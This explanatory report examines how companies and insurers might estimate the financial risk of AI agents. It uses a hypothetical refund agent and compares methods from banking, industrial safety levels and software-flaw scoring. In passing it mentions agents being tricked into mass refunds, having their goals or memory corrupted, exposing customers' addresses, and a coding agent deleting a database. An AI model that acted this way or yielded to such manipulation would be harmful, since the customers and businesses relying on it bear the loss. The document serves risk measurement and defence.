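Suppose one expert thinks the refund agent's exploit would most likely cost $1 million but could cost anything from $200,000 to $5 million. The average is about $1.53 million. A second expert has the same best guess but a range of $800,000 to $1.2 million, so the average is $1 million. With a 2% chance of an exploit each year, the first expert's expected annual loss is about $30,700 and the second's is $20,000. The second figure is lower because that expert is more confident about the cost, even though they haven't identified any reason why the agent is safer.

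The human and simulated experts also disagreed. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total risk by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value, apparently having overlooked that value.

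Comparing two sets of estimates can't show which is closer to the truth, and the study doesn't test either against later losses. Even the starting values are uncertain, because victims often hide attacks and attackers mostly reveal their successes. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The risk model also assumes AI capabilities from more than a year ago, and newer AI models are far better at cyberattacks.

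The approach could still help with the refund agent. The company could ask fraud specialists how likely a mass exploit would be if the agent resisted 99% of test attacks, and how likely if it resisted 99.9%. A new test result would then change the estimated loss by an amount the specialists had agreed on beforehand.

### How insurers price agents in 2026

An insurer has to set a premium that covers the expected payout, its own costs and a margin for uncertainty. If a policy paid for the refund agent's losses above $50,000 a year, the expected payout would be about $19,000 a year. But if the insurer knew only that the chance of an exploit was between 0.5% and 10%, the expected payout could range from about $5,000 to $96,000. The insurer may then charge for the worst case or refuse to cover the agent.

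Few insurers calculate anything like this for agents. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an opinion piece by Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, describes several approaches:

| Insurer | Basis for cover or price |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if an AI system's performance falls below an agreed level |
| Armilla | Evaluates the AI system |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Certifies the system after thousands of simulated attacks, then insures it |
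| Testudo | Uses data on AI lawsuits |
| Cowbell | Added AI factors to its ratings of cyber risk |
| Many ordinary technology insurers | Use revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims |

The last approach would give two companies of the same size and type the same price even if one limited refunds to $200 and the other had no limit. The specialists' tests seem more relevant, but Proeve objects that a test isn't independent when the insurer runs it. Proeve has also seen no public demonstration of all the steps an insurer needs to get from a test result to the frequency of losses, their size and their effect across many customers.

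Specialist cover is still small. The CSIS think-tank report *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives limits of up to $25 million per customer at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in November Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms' liability for AI agents, covering situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out.

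Most insurers that consider AI ask how a company governs it, such as who approves a new system and whether a person oversees it. According to CSIS, underwriters at Beazley now ask such questions as a condition of cover. Insurance Thought Leadership compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when applicants said they used multi-factor authentication but often hadn't set it up properly. Insurers only began checking after a wave of ransomware claims. Munich Re also thinks extra questions aren't enough, and its research scientists are looking for ways to measure the risk of models whose workings they can't inspect (Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here*).

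Human oversight may also become a weaker reason for a low premium. The broker Lockton warns that agents' transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape (2026), *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). The actuary Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, identifies two other pricing problems: agents leave thin audit trails, and the same agent may behave differently each time.

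Many insurers are also securing the right to exclude AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, already offers an exclusion for generative AI and confirmed in July that it was drafting one for agents. Insurers that file for exclusions may not use them, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. Some changes are less visible. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are narrowing cover through new definitions and exceptions for AI systems' outputs, decisions or use of outside tools.

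Cyber insurers have been less restrictive. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, most are clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. But those policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access, and an agent can cause a loss while using access that the company deliberately gave it. Some insurers may therefore decide that a costly decision is not a cyber event if the agent was working as designed. A cyber policy might well pay if the refund agent showed a customer's address to someone else, but the insurer could dispute a claim for refunds the agent gave to 5,000 people who had learned what to say to it.

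Insurers also worry about many customers having losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 2% chance a year of a $1 million exploit. If the exploits are independent, the insurer pays $2 million a year on average and more than $5 million in fewer than one year in 50. If all 100 companies' agents run on the same model and the same trick works on all of them, the average is still $2 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $100 million in the other. The insurer can't tell which of these situations it is in from an estimate for one agent, even an accurate one.

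In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI (Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The survey counted professionals rather than customers, so it can't give a loss rate. The size of a typical loss is also unclear. CSIS lists cases in which AI produced false content, with amounts ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

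### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics can object that if nobody knows how often agents suffer mass exploits, "2%" may be only a guess, and a figure as exact as "$27,200" makes it look like a measurement. The figures can also become outdated whenever a supplier changes the model, and they leave out harms that can't be measured in money. A wrong number could do more damage than a vague label if managers trust it more.

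Kovrr, which sells risk estimates, accepts much of this. Its advice is to state which frequencies come from comparable events and which are judgement. An agent compromised through a stolen password resembles other password thefts, for which there are plenty of data. There are only a few examples of attackers changing an agent's goals or corrupting its memory, so Kovrr would give a range for those. The refund agent's estimate might look like this:

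| Input | Central estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 120,000 | Known | Logs |
| Rate of wrongful refunds | 0.05% | 0.016% to 0.12% | Audit of 10,000 cases |
| Serious attempts at a mass exploit | 0.2 a year | 0.04 to 1 | Fraud against similar shops |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 2% to 50% | Judgement, with some test results |
| Cost of a mass exploit | $1 million | $200,000 to $5 million | Judgement about how soon staff would notice |

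The routine loss is between about $2,300 and $16,800 a year. The expected loss from the exploit is far less certain. It would be $160 a year if all three inputs were at the bottom of their ranges and $2.5 million if all were at the top, but both extremes are unlikely. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, a reasonable 90% range for the result is roughly $1,200 to $325,000. Averaged over that uncertainty, the expected loss is about $80,000 a year, four times the $20,000 that results from treating the central estimates as exact. The critics are therefore right about the bare figure of $27,200, which should always be given with its range.

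Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers, unlike labels, let experts find exactly where they disagree. The FAIR Institute's supplier example supports their point. Readers can tell that its total is wrong because the example lists the number of scans, the error rate and the cost of each email. If the FAIR Institute had just rated the agent "critical", readers couldn't have found the mistake.

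This reply works well for the routine loss. If the error rate is 0.05%, a full audit of next year's cases should find between about 45 and 75 wrongful refunds. If it finds 200, the estimate was wrong. The reply is much weaker for the exploit. If the chance of an exploit is 2% a year, the company has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and if it is 10% a year, the company still has a 35% chance. Ten quiet years would therefore be weak evidence about which figure was right, and the company will probably have replaced the model several times by then. People can criticise the assumptions behind the 2%, but one company can't test the figure from its own experience.

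A wide range can still be enough for a decision. Suppose that, for $1,000 a year, the payment system could stop all refunds once they reached $100,000 in a day. If staff always investigated a stoppage before allowing more refunds, the cap would cut the loss from a $1 million exploit to $100,000. It would save about $1,100 a year on average at the bottom of the 90% range and far more at the top, so the company should buy it without waiting for a better estimate. An insurer would find it harder to set a premium from the same range.

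Harms that money doesn't capture should be reported separately. The $27,200 figure excludes harm to customers whose addresses the agent reveals or whose refunds it wrongly refuses. If the agent refuses 120 valid $80 refunds a year, customers lose $9,600, more than the company's own routine loss. The company can report that loss in dollars, but for privacy breaches it should report the number of people affected and describe the worst plausible case. Assigning $5,000 to each breach would hide how much the harm varies between customers.

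No method can give a meaningful probability for a failure nobody has thought of, but the company can still limit its cost. Kovrr suggests multiplying how fast an agent acts by how long staff take to notice a problem, and the company can measure both. If the refund agent can pay 500 refunds an hour and staff take ten hours to notice, the company could lose $1 million, whatever the cause. If they notice within an hour, it could lose $100,000.

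## How other industries made risk figures comparable

Two companies could each estimate the expected loss from their refund agents, but an insurer shouldn't compare the figures if each company made its own guesses about how often attempts to trick the agent succeed and how soon staff notice. Banks, chemical plants and software security teams had a similar problem before AI agents existed, and each field has partly solved it, slowly and with some difficulty.

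### Banks: the same borrowers, different risk weights

A bank needs capital, mostly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Under the rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, riskier assets require more capital. The bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. For example, a $100 loan with a weight of 50% counts as $50. The bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets.

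Supervisors let many large banks use their own models to calculate risk weights. The main inputs are the probability that a borrower defaults within a year and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. Lower estimates reduce the capital a bank must hold, so banks have much the same reason to rate risk low as a team that wants to launch its agent.

In June 2012, average credit risk weights at 67 banks ranged from 11% to 62%. A bank at 11% might have had very safe loans or a model that understated their risk, and investors couldn't tell which. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) tried to separate the two explanations using supervisors' data on about 100 banks. It attributed up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights to real differences in what the banks held, and the rest to differences in the practices of banks and their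 supervisors.

The Committee then gave 32 banks the same list of borrowers: 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported the estimates it already used in practice for the borrowers it had dealings with. Since the borrowers were the same, nearly all of the remaining spread in the estimates had to come from the banks' methods.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of how much of a loan they would lose in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. If one bank expects to lose 20% of a loan in a default and another expects to lose 50%, the second bank's risk weight is 2.5 times as high, other things being equal.

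To see how much this mattered, the Committee assumed that every bank had a capital ratio of 10%, then replaced each bank's risk weights with the median for the same borrowers. The ratio stayed within one percentage point of 10% at 22 of the 32 banks. The lowest ratio was 7.8%, which implies a 28% increase in that bank's risk-weighted assets, and the highest was 11.8%. These figures assume that the borrowers on the list were typical of each bank's lending to governments, banks and companies, although the list covered less than 10% of the average bank's corporate exposure.

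Large companies and governments rarely default, so nobody knew the true risk, and a bank with an outlying estimate wasn't necessarily wrong. When supervisors visited 12 of the banks, they found that some outliers had applied data about mid-sized firms to very large ones, or had adjusted their estimates by judgement because they had so few defaults to learn from. Raters of AI agents should probably expect the same pattern for rare disasters. They would agree fairly well on how the risks rank but poorly on how large they are, and insurers need to know the size.

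The rules that followed limited banks' use of their own models. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) bars banks from using the most flexible type of model for large companies and financial institutions, and from using any internal model for shares or for operational risk (the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems). Where models are still allowed, it sets minimum values for inputs such as the probability of default. A bank's total risk-weighted assets also can't be less than 72.5% of the amount calculated with the regulators' standard method.

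Suppose the standard method gives $100 billion for each of two banks. If one bank's own models give $60 billion and the other's give $70 billion, both have to report $72.5 billion. The floor therefore makes the figures more alike partly by hiding differences, some of which may be real. The Committee planned to introduce the floor in stages from 2022 to 2027, but the EU started applying the new standards only in 2025.

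### What a decade of benchmarking achieved

The European Banking Authority (EBA) now runs such comparisons every year. For its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), 43 banks valued the same 105 financial instruments and estimated the risk of portfolios made from them. To measure dispersion, the EBA ranks the banks' figures, takes the two that are a quarter of the way from the bottom and from the top, and divides their difference by their sum. The last column below converts the average dispersion into dollars. The 8% for the standard method comes from an EBA press release (2026).

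| Measure | Average dispersion | If the lower bank reports $100, the upper one reports about |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' standard method, based on sensitivity to market prices | 8% | $117 |
| Value at risk, a loss that the portfolio should rarely exceed | 14% | $133 |
| The same measure for a period of market stress | 27% | $174 |
| Charge for defaults and downgrades | 43% | $251 |

The banks' figures agreed more closely when the banks had fewer choices to make. The stress measure varied less among banks that used the same historical crisis. Value at risk varied less among banks that used the same general type of model, though their figures still differed. Dispersion in value at risk was 18% in 2020, rose to 27% in 2021 and has been 14% in the last two exercises.

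One of the largest improvements came from clearer instructions rather than changes to models. The dispersion in banks' valuations of currency instruments fell from 19% in the 2024 exercise to only 3% a year later, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to record one type of contract. Before that, some of the dispersion arose because banks were valuing different things, like the three banks that each rated a different part of a refund agent.

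The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) compares banks' own loans, so it can't separate differences in method from differences in risk as cleanly. With the most extreme banks excluded, the range of average default probabilities for corporate loans narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. Past default rates explain only part of the remaining range. In several portfolios, supervisors judged about 10% to 13% of the estimates too low without good reason, but they rarely found more than 5% too high, as the incentive would suggest.

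In 2016 the EBA set out a programme to repair banks' credit models. Most of the changes were due by January 2022, but the work was still going on in several countries in late 2025. The work depends on supervisors who can demand a bank's estimates, visit the people who made them and order changes. A bank's refund agent might come under that kind of scrutiny, but a retailer's has no such supervisor.

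### Safety levels with numbers attached

A chemical plant may have a sensor and a valve that stop the flow into a tank when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in the late 1990s, assigns each protective function of this kind one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level corresponds to a range for how likely the function is to fail dangerously, leaving people unprotected. The component maker PR electronics lists the ranges below, with one scale for functions that seldom have to act and another for those that act often or continuously.

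| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The plant's owner first works out which level the shut-off needs. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years, and the owner will accept an explosion at most once in 5,000 years, the shut-off may fail no more than once in the 500 times it is needed, which is within SIL 2.

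Engineers then have to demonstrate that the equipment is good enough. The main danger is a hidden fault, such as a valve that has seized without anyone noticing. Regular proof tests find such faults, and on average a fault will have been there for half the time between tests. For a single shut-off, the chance of failure when needed is therefore roughly

failure rate × time between tests / 2.

If the shut-off develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 250 years and staff test it every year, the result is 0.004 × 1 / 2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. If they test it only every ten years, the result is 1 in 50, and the same equipment drops to SIL 1.

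Adding a second, identical shut-off helps less if a single cause, such as corrosion, could disable both. If the two failed independently, the chance that both would be unavailable when needed would be about 1 in 190,000. If one failure in ten affects both, the chance is about 1 in 5,000. The IEC (2010) gives engineers a method for estimating such shared failures in hardware. A company that uses one AI agent to check another built on the same model has a similar problem but no equivalent method.

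The engineering company ABB explains that, in addition to doing the calculation, engineers must meet architectural constraints, which limit the level a design can receive if it has too little backup. They must also show systematic capability, meaning that the developers took adequate precautions against design mistakes.

Those precautions matter most for software, which was hard to fit into the scheme. Valves wear out at somewhat random times, and a manufacturer can count the failures among thousands of identical ones. Software doesn't wear out, but a program that mishandles a certain pressure reading will normally do so every time that reading occurs, and so will every copy. Its failure rate depends on how often the reading comes up, which can differ from one plant to the next. For software, the standard therefore relies largely on tables of development and testing methods, which become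 more demanding at higher levels. Showing that a team used the right methods is only indirect evidence of how often its program will fail.

Testing can't easily fill the gap. To be 95% confident that continuously running software meets the upper limit for SIL 1, a tester needs about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. SIL 4 requires about 34,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would divide these times by 1,000 if the copies met a realistic variety of conditions. However, any significant change to the software would put the old results in doubt.

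AI agents are even harder to rate, because the same message can produce different replies and a supplier may update the model every few months. They lack the stability and long failure records that the hardware figures depend on. However, a SIL describes only the plant's shut-off. The refund agent's daily cap of $100,000 is ordinary software that does one simple thing. The company could test the cap by trying to exceed it a few thousand times in varied ways, then give a defensible figure for it even if it couldn't give one for the agent.

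The numerical ranges let a buyer compare shut-offs from different manufacturers if the assumptions about use and testing match. But companies have to collect failure data, document the design and keep testing for as long as the plant runs. Adoption was also slow. Ladkin (2008) described the standard as still entering the mainstream a decade after publication, although Britain's safety regulator was already using it to judge whether companies had reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable.

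### Software flaws: from severity to probability

CVSS gave the software industry a common score for severity, though raters often disagree on a flaw's score. Security teams then used the score to decide what to fix first, but that decision also depends on whether anyone is likely to attack the flaw. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found recorded attempts to exploit only 6.4% of 192,035 published flaws over six and a half years.

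The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) supplies the missing probability by estimating the chance that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Security companies contribute attack records from sensors around the world, and a machine-learning model looks for patterns in about 1,500 facts about each flaw, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains both EPSS and CVSS, publishes new scores every day for free.

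Anyone with the attack records can check the forecasts after 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 on data up to the end of October 2022, then compared its forecasts for 1 December with the attacks seen over the next 30 days. The forecasts were well calibrated. Attackers tried to exploit about 10% of the flaws with a score near 10%, and the scores matched the attack rates similarly at higher levels. The average squared error was 0.016. Giving every flaw the same 4% chance, roughly the overall rate that month, would have produced an error of about 0.040.

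EPSS lets companies catch the same share of attacked flaws with far fewer fixes. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit, but it would have meant fixing 58% of all published flaws. Fixing those with the highest EPSS scores would have covered the same share with 7%. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports a similar drop for the 2025 version, from 51% of flaws to 6%. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scores 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. On this scale, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025.

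Those results all come from people who build EPSS, and an independent test was less favorable. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) took each flaw's scores 30 days after publication and assumed a team had time to examine only the top 5%. They counted how many of those flaws the US government added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days.

| | Flaws published March to December 2025 | Flaws published January to March 2026 |
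|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws the team could examine | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to the list | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, chosen by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Chosen by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Chosen by neither | 21 | 6 |

CVSS did poorly partly because so many flaws share a score. In the 2025 group, Martinuz and Ceravolo had to fill 1,678 of its 1,919 places with flaws tied at 9.8, which they chose in order of publication. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only nine of the 40, so EPSS clearly did better. In the 2026 group, CVSS could have caught between one and five of the 11, a range too wide to show which system did better.

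EPSS caught 40% of the listed flaws in the 2025 group, far below the 82% in the earlier test, but the two tests measured different things. Jacobs and colleagues counted any observed attempt to exploit a flaw within 30 days, even if attackers had been using that flaw for years. Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at fairly new flaws and excluded any already on the government's list, which probably made prediction harder. They also used a six-month window that EPSS wasn't designed for.

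Even a perfectly accurate EPSS score would be only part of a risk estimate. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* points out that the score leaves out how much damage an attack would do and what safeguards a particular company has. It also gives the chance of an attempt somewhere in the world, which is much higher than most companies' own chance of being attacked. The sensors mostly watch for known kinds of network attack, so they miss others.

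The scores also depend on the model version. On the day version 5 came out, one flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*. The new model is the most likely explanation, since the score had barely moved in the previous two months. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) sensibly recommends recording the date and model version with every score.

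EPSS is free to use but expensive to run, as Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* acknowledges. Its maintainers need a constant supply of attack data and have to keep rebuilding the model. Version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years as conditions changed. FIRST doesn't publish the underlying data or the model's code, so outsiders can test the forecasts but can't reproduce them.

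The forecasts are comparable because every published flaw has an identification number and everyone is predicting the same event. AI agent failures have no shared numbering system and no agreed event to predict. One company may count a refund to a dishonest customer as an incident while another treats it as an ordinary business cost, and a coding agent that deletes a database has failed in a different way. There is also no network of sensors that records such events across companies.

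### How far agents could meet these conditions

Agents make decisions very quickly, which gives them one advantage over banks' borrowers. At an error rate of 0.05%, the refund agent produces ten wrongful refunds in about two months, so an audit of all its cases could provide a useful record before the next model update. For everyday errors, the lack of a long history may not matter much.

For rare events such as the mass exploit, companies would have to pool their records. If 500 similar companies each had a 2% chance of an exploit in a given year, they could expect ten that year. The count would be useful only if the companies defined the event the same way and also reported the years without one.

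Companies could agree on a definition without waiting for a regulator, but getting access to their logs and loss records is harder. The Basel Committee asked each bank only about its actual borrowers, because an estimate that affects a bank's capital is more informative than an answer to a hypothetical question. An insurer could create similar pressure by requiring logs and loss records for cover. However, it would see only its own customers' data, and companies with the worst records would have the strongest reason to look for an insurer without that requirement.

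## What a shared standard would have to specify

A shared standard for rating AI agents would have to specify eight things. For each one, the table gives the failure it prevents and a test that an outsider could run on any proposed standard.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A stated object and version | Three banks rate three different parts of a refund agent and call them all medium | A stranger can list, from the record alone, what the agent may do and which version the rating covers |
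| A common unit of exposure | A vendor looks safer by counting messages instead of conversations | Two companies count the cases in the same log and get the same number |
| Severity scales for money and for other harms | An agent improves its rating by refusing every refund | Harm that falls only on customers changes the rating record |
| Bands with numerical limits | One reader takes "low" to mean a 1% chance and another takes it to mean 20% | People who see the label can state the range behind it |
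| A combination rule that suits the scales | The label depends on whether "high" counts as 3 or 5 | Renumbering the levels never changes which of two agents ranks higher, but raising the refund limit from $200 to $20,000 changes the result |
| An evidence grade and a range | A guess looks like a measurement | Readers can tell counts from guesses, and later counts fall inside the stated ranges as often as promised |
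| Agreement across organisations | Each company is consistent, but no two companies match | Several organisations rate the same reference agents and reach a pass mark set beforehand |
| Re-rating after changes | A company relies on a rating of last year's model | Someone changes a tool or limit on a test copy, and the rating lapses |

### Counting cases and harms

A standard that required reporting the number of cases would also have to define a case. The refund agent's conversations might average eight messages each. If the company counted messages instead of conversations, the agent's rate of wrongful refunds would drop from 0.05% to about 0.006%, making it look eight times as safe.

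For customer service agents, a case could be one customer request, from the first message to the final outcome. A coding agent would need a different unit, such as one finished change to a program. Buyers could then compare error rates only between agents of the same kind, but could compare yearly losses between any two agents.

Keeping the error rate separate from the number of cases also lets vendors and buyers share the work. A shop with 1,200 cases a year can't audit 10,000 of them. But a vendor could pool the logs of 100 such shops and publish an error rate, which each shop would multiply by its own number of cases. The result would hold only for shops with similar settings and customers.

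Harms that money doesn't capture need their own scales. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discusses this problem for the most advanced AI models. Where possible, it would define each tier as a given chance of a given amount of harm, measured in lives, money or another unit. Where those estimates would be too uncertain, it would describe a harmful scenario and place the full version in the top tier and partial versions in lower ones.

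A privacy scale for the refund agent might start with one customer's address reaching a stranger. The next level might be thousands of addresses reaching strangers, and the top level an address reaching someone who wants to hurt the customer. Two companies could place an incident on this scale without agreeing on a dollar value for the harm. Whoever wrote the scale would still have to decide that one dangerous disclosure is worse than thousands of harmless ones, and some people would disagree.

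### From figures to a label

Dollar losses and privacy breaches can't be added, so a company that needs a single label could use the worst one in the record. Renumbering the levels would not change which label that is, as long as their order stays the same.

Each figure also needs a grade for its evidence. A simple scale would be:

- **A:** a random audit of live cases
- **B:** tests, or incomplete counts such as complaints
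- **C:** similar events elsewhere
- **D:** judgement.

An estimate would get the grade of its weakest input. The refund agent's expected loss from a mass exploit would get a D, because it depends on a guess about how often an attempt would succeed.

A standard would also need a rule for estimates close to a boundary. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers to keep borderline systems from being placed in too low a tier, with smaller buffers where measurement is more accurate. One version would call an agent low risk only if the top of its estimated range was below $10,000 a year. A company with poor evidence would have a wide range and often a worse label, which would give it a reason to do more audits.

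The company would also have a reason to report a range that is too narrow. A standards body could detect this by comparing many companies' ranges with their later counts. If 100 companies each give a 90% range for next year's wrongful refunds, about 90 of the counts should fall inside. If only 60 do, the ranges were too narrow. This check works only for common errors.

### Reference agents and expiry

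To test whether ratings agree, a standards body could prepare complete files on about 20 reference agents, including settings, logs and test results, and ask at least ten organisations to rate every agent. A reasonable pass mark might be an alpha of 0.67 for the labels, plus loss estimates that differ by no more than a factor of three for most pairs of organisations. The body should keep some of the files secret until the test so that organisations can't adjust their methods to fit them.

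Ratings also need to expire, because they can become outdated even if nobody changes the agent. OWASP lists three reasons to repeat an AIVSS assessment: a significant change to the system, a change in the threats it faces, and a scheduled review. Caputo and colleagues note that a new technique for getting round safeguards could move an already released model into a higher tier. If another retailer's customers found wording that extracted refunds from an agent built on the same model, the refund agent's 2% estimate would immediately be out of date.

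### Measuring risk is not the same as accepting it

A company's risk tolerance should not affect its risk measurements. A retailer with profits of $50 million a year could reasonably accept a 2% chance of losing $100,000, while a shop with $60,000 in the bank might refuse. If both ran the same agent with the same exposure, they should record the same figures, even if they made different decisions. Scoring methods that let each company choose its own weights mix risk tolerance into the measurement, so a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the agent is safe or that the company accepts more risk.

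A company can decide how much of its own money to risk on a refund agent, but its customers lose money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. For advanced AI, Caputo and colleagues argue that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, because companies face competitive pressure to cut corners. A refund agent needs little public debate, but a regulator could still set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals and let the company decide how much of its own money to risk.

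### A completed record for the refund agent

Suppose the company has installed the $100,000 daily cap on refunds. Even its lowest estimate for the cost of a mass exploit was $200,000, so an exploit should now reach the cap and cost about $100,000 whenever the cap works. The main remaining uncertainty is how often an exploit happens. The earlier ranges for attempts and their chance of success give a central estimate of 2% a year and a 90% range of about 0.2% to 20%. The average over that range is about 5%, so the expected loss is 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 a year.

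All the entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The refund agent in live customer service, including the staff who handle refunds above $200 | Tool settings and credentials |
| Version | Model, instructions and settings in force on 5 December 2026 | Attached list |
| Owner and rater | Head of customer service; the risk team, which doesn't report to the owner | |
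| Exposure | 120,000 customer requests a year | A: full logs |
| Safeguards counted | $200 limit per order; $100,000 daily cap; account locks; staff review of larger refunds | B: 3,000 attempts to exceed the cap all failed; approval log checked |
| Wrongful refunds | 0.05% of cases (0.016% to 0.12%), costing $7,200 a year ($2,300 to $16,800) | A: audit of 10,000 cases |
| Mass exploit | 2% chance a year (0.2% to 20%), costing $5,000 a year on average | D: judgement |
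| Expected loss to the company | About $12,000 a year ($5,000 to $28,000) | D: weakest input |
| A bad year | $100,000 if the cap works; $1 million or more if it fails | D: judgement |
| Loss to customers | 120 valid refunds refused, costing $9,600 a year ($4,600 to $17,700) | A: same audit |
| Privacy | About two customers a year have their address shown to someone else; at worst, that person is dangerous to them | B: complaints, so probably too low |
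| Not estimated | Damage to reputation; failures nobody has thought of | |
| Financial label | Medium ($10,000 to $100,000 a year) | |
| Expiry | 5 June 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools, credentials or limits change, or if a new trick works on the same model | |

Before the company installed the cap, its expected loss was about $87,000 a year, which is also in the medium band. The cap prevents most of that loss, but a label based on the average alone would have stayed at medium. A label that included the safety buffer would have improved from high to medium, because the top of the earlier range was well above $100,000.

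### AIVSS and AIUC-1

AIVSS is the most detailed published candidate, but it is still a draft. Spektion describes it as early-stage and at version 0.8 in mid-2026, and version 1.0 does not seem to have come out by early December. Volunteers write it for OWASP, which relies on donations, memberships and sponsors.

AIVSS has a printed rubric, clear reasons for reassessment and one encouraging test of agreement, though that test used an older formula. But it scores a flaw rather than a deployment, has no unit of exposure and gives no range. The numerical limits of its bands don't correspond to any amount of harm. OWASP took the bands from CVSS but warns that the two systems' scores aren't directly comparable, so a score of 7.2 is "high" in both but doesn't mean the same thing.

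OWASP published version 0.8 jointly with AIUC-1, according to Huang, and provides a guide that matches the two. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents. Fortune (2025) reported an initial $15 million round for AIUC led by Nat Friedman's fund NFDG, with the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the investors. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) gives the amount raised as $40 million. The Cloud Security Alliance, one of the standard's technical contributors, lists Stanford, MIT, MITRE, Google Cloud and Cisco among the others.

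*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Zeltser, describes a certification with more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy. An auditor reviews the evidence each year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. The frequent tests are a strength, but AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. A buyer could easily end up using a version that nobody tested.

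Zeltser's main concern is AIUC's incentives. The company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money.

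That answer is partly convincing, since rating agencies didn't pay when their ratings were wrong. But it applies only to losses the insurance covers. A customer who never receives an $80 refund is unlikely to make a claim, so AIUC has little financial reason to find that error.

A certificate also doesn't measure risk, since two certified refund agents could have refund limits of $200 and $20,000. AIUC could eventually measure risk better than most, because an insurer that also tests agents can compare test results with insurance claims. It would have to publish those comparisons before other companies could use them.

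### MLCommons

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, started its work on agents by asking what evaluations someone would need before launching an agent that can place an order or issue a refund (MLCommons, 2025). The consortium relies largely on its members for funding, and its partners include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several universities. Some of the companies that help write the tests therefore sell products that the tests would cover.

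*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a series of levels for each task. At the lowest level, research suggests that agents may be able to do the task. To move up, a product must do the task correctly, then stay within the task. Next it must protect confidential data, remain under the user's control and cope with unusual situations. The last two levels require it to resist attacks and to behave consistently and helpfully. Testers don't build the harder tests until some product is ready for them, which saves a lot of work.

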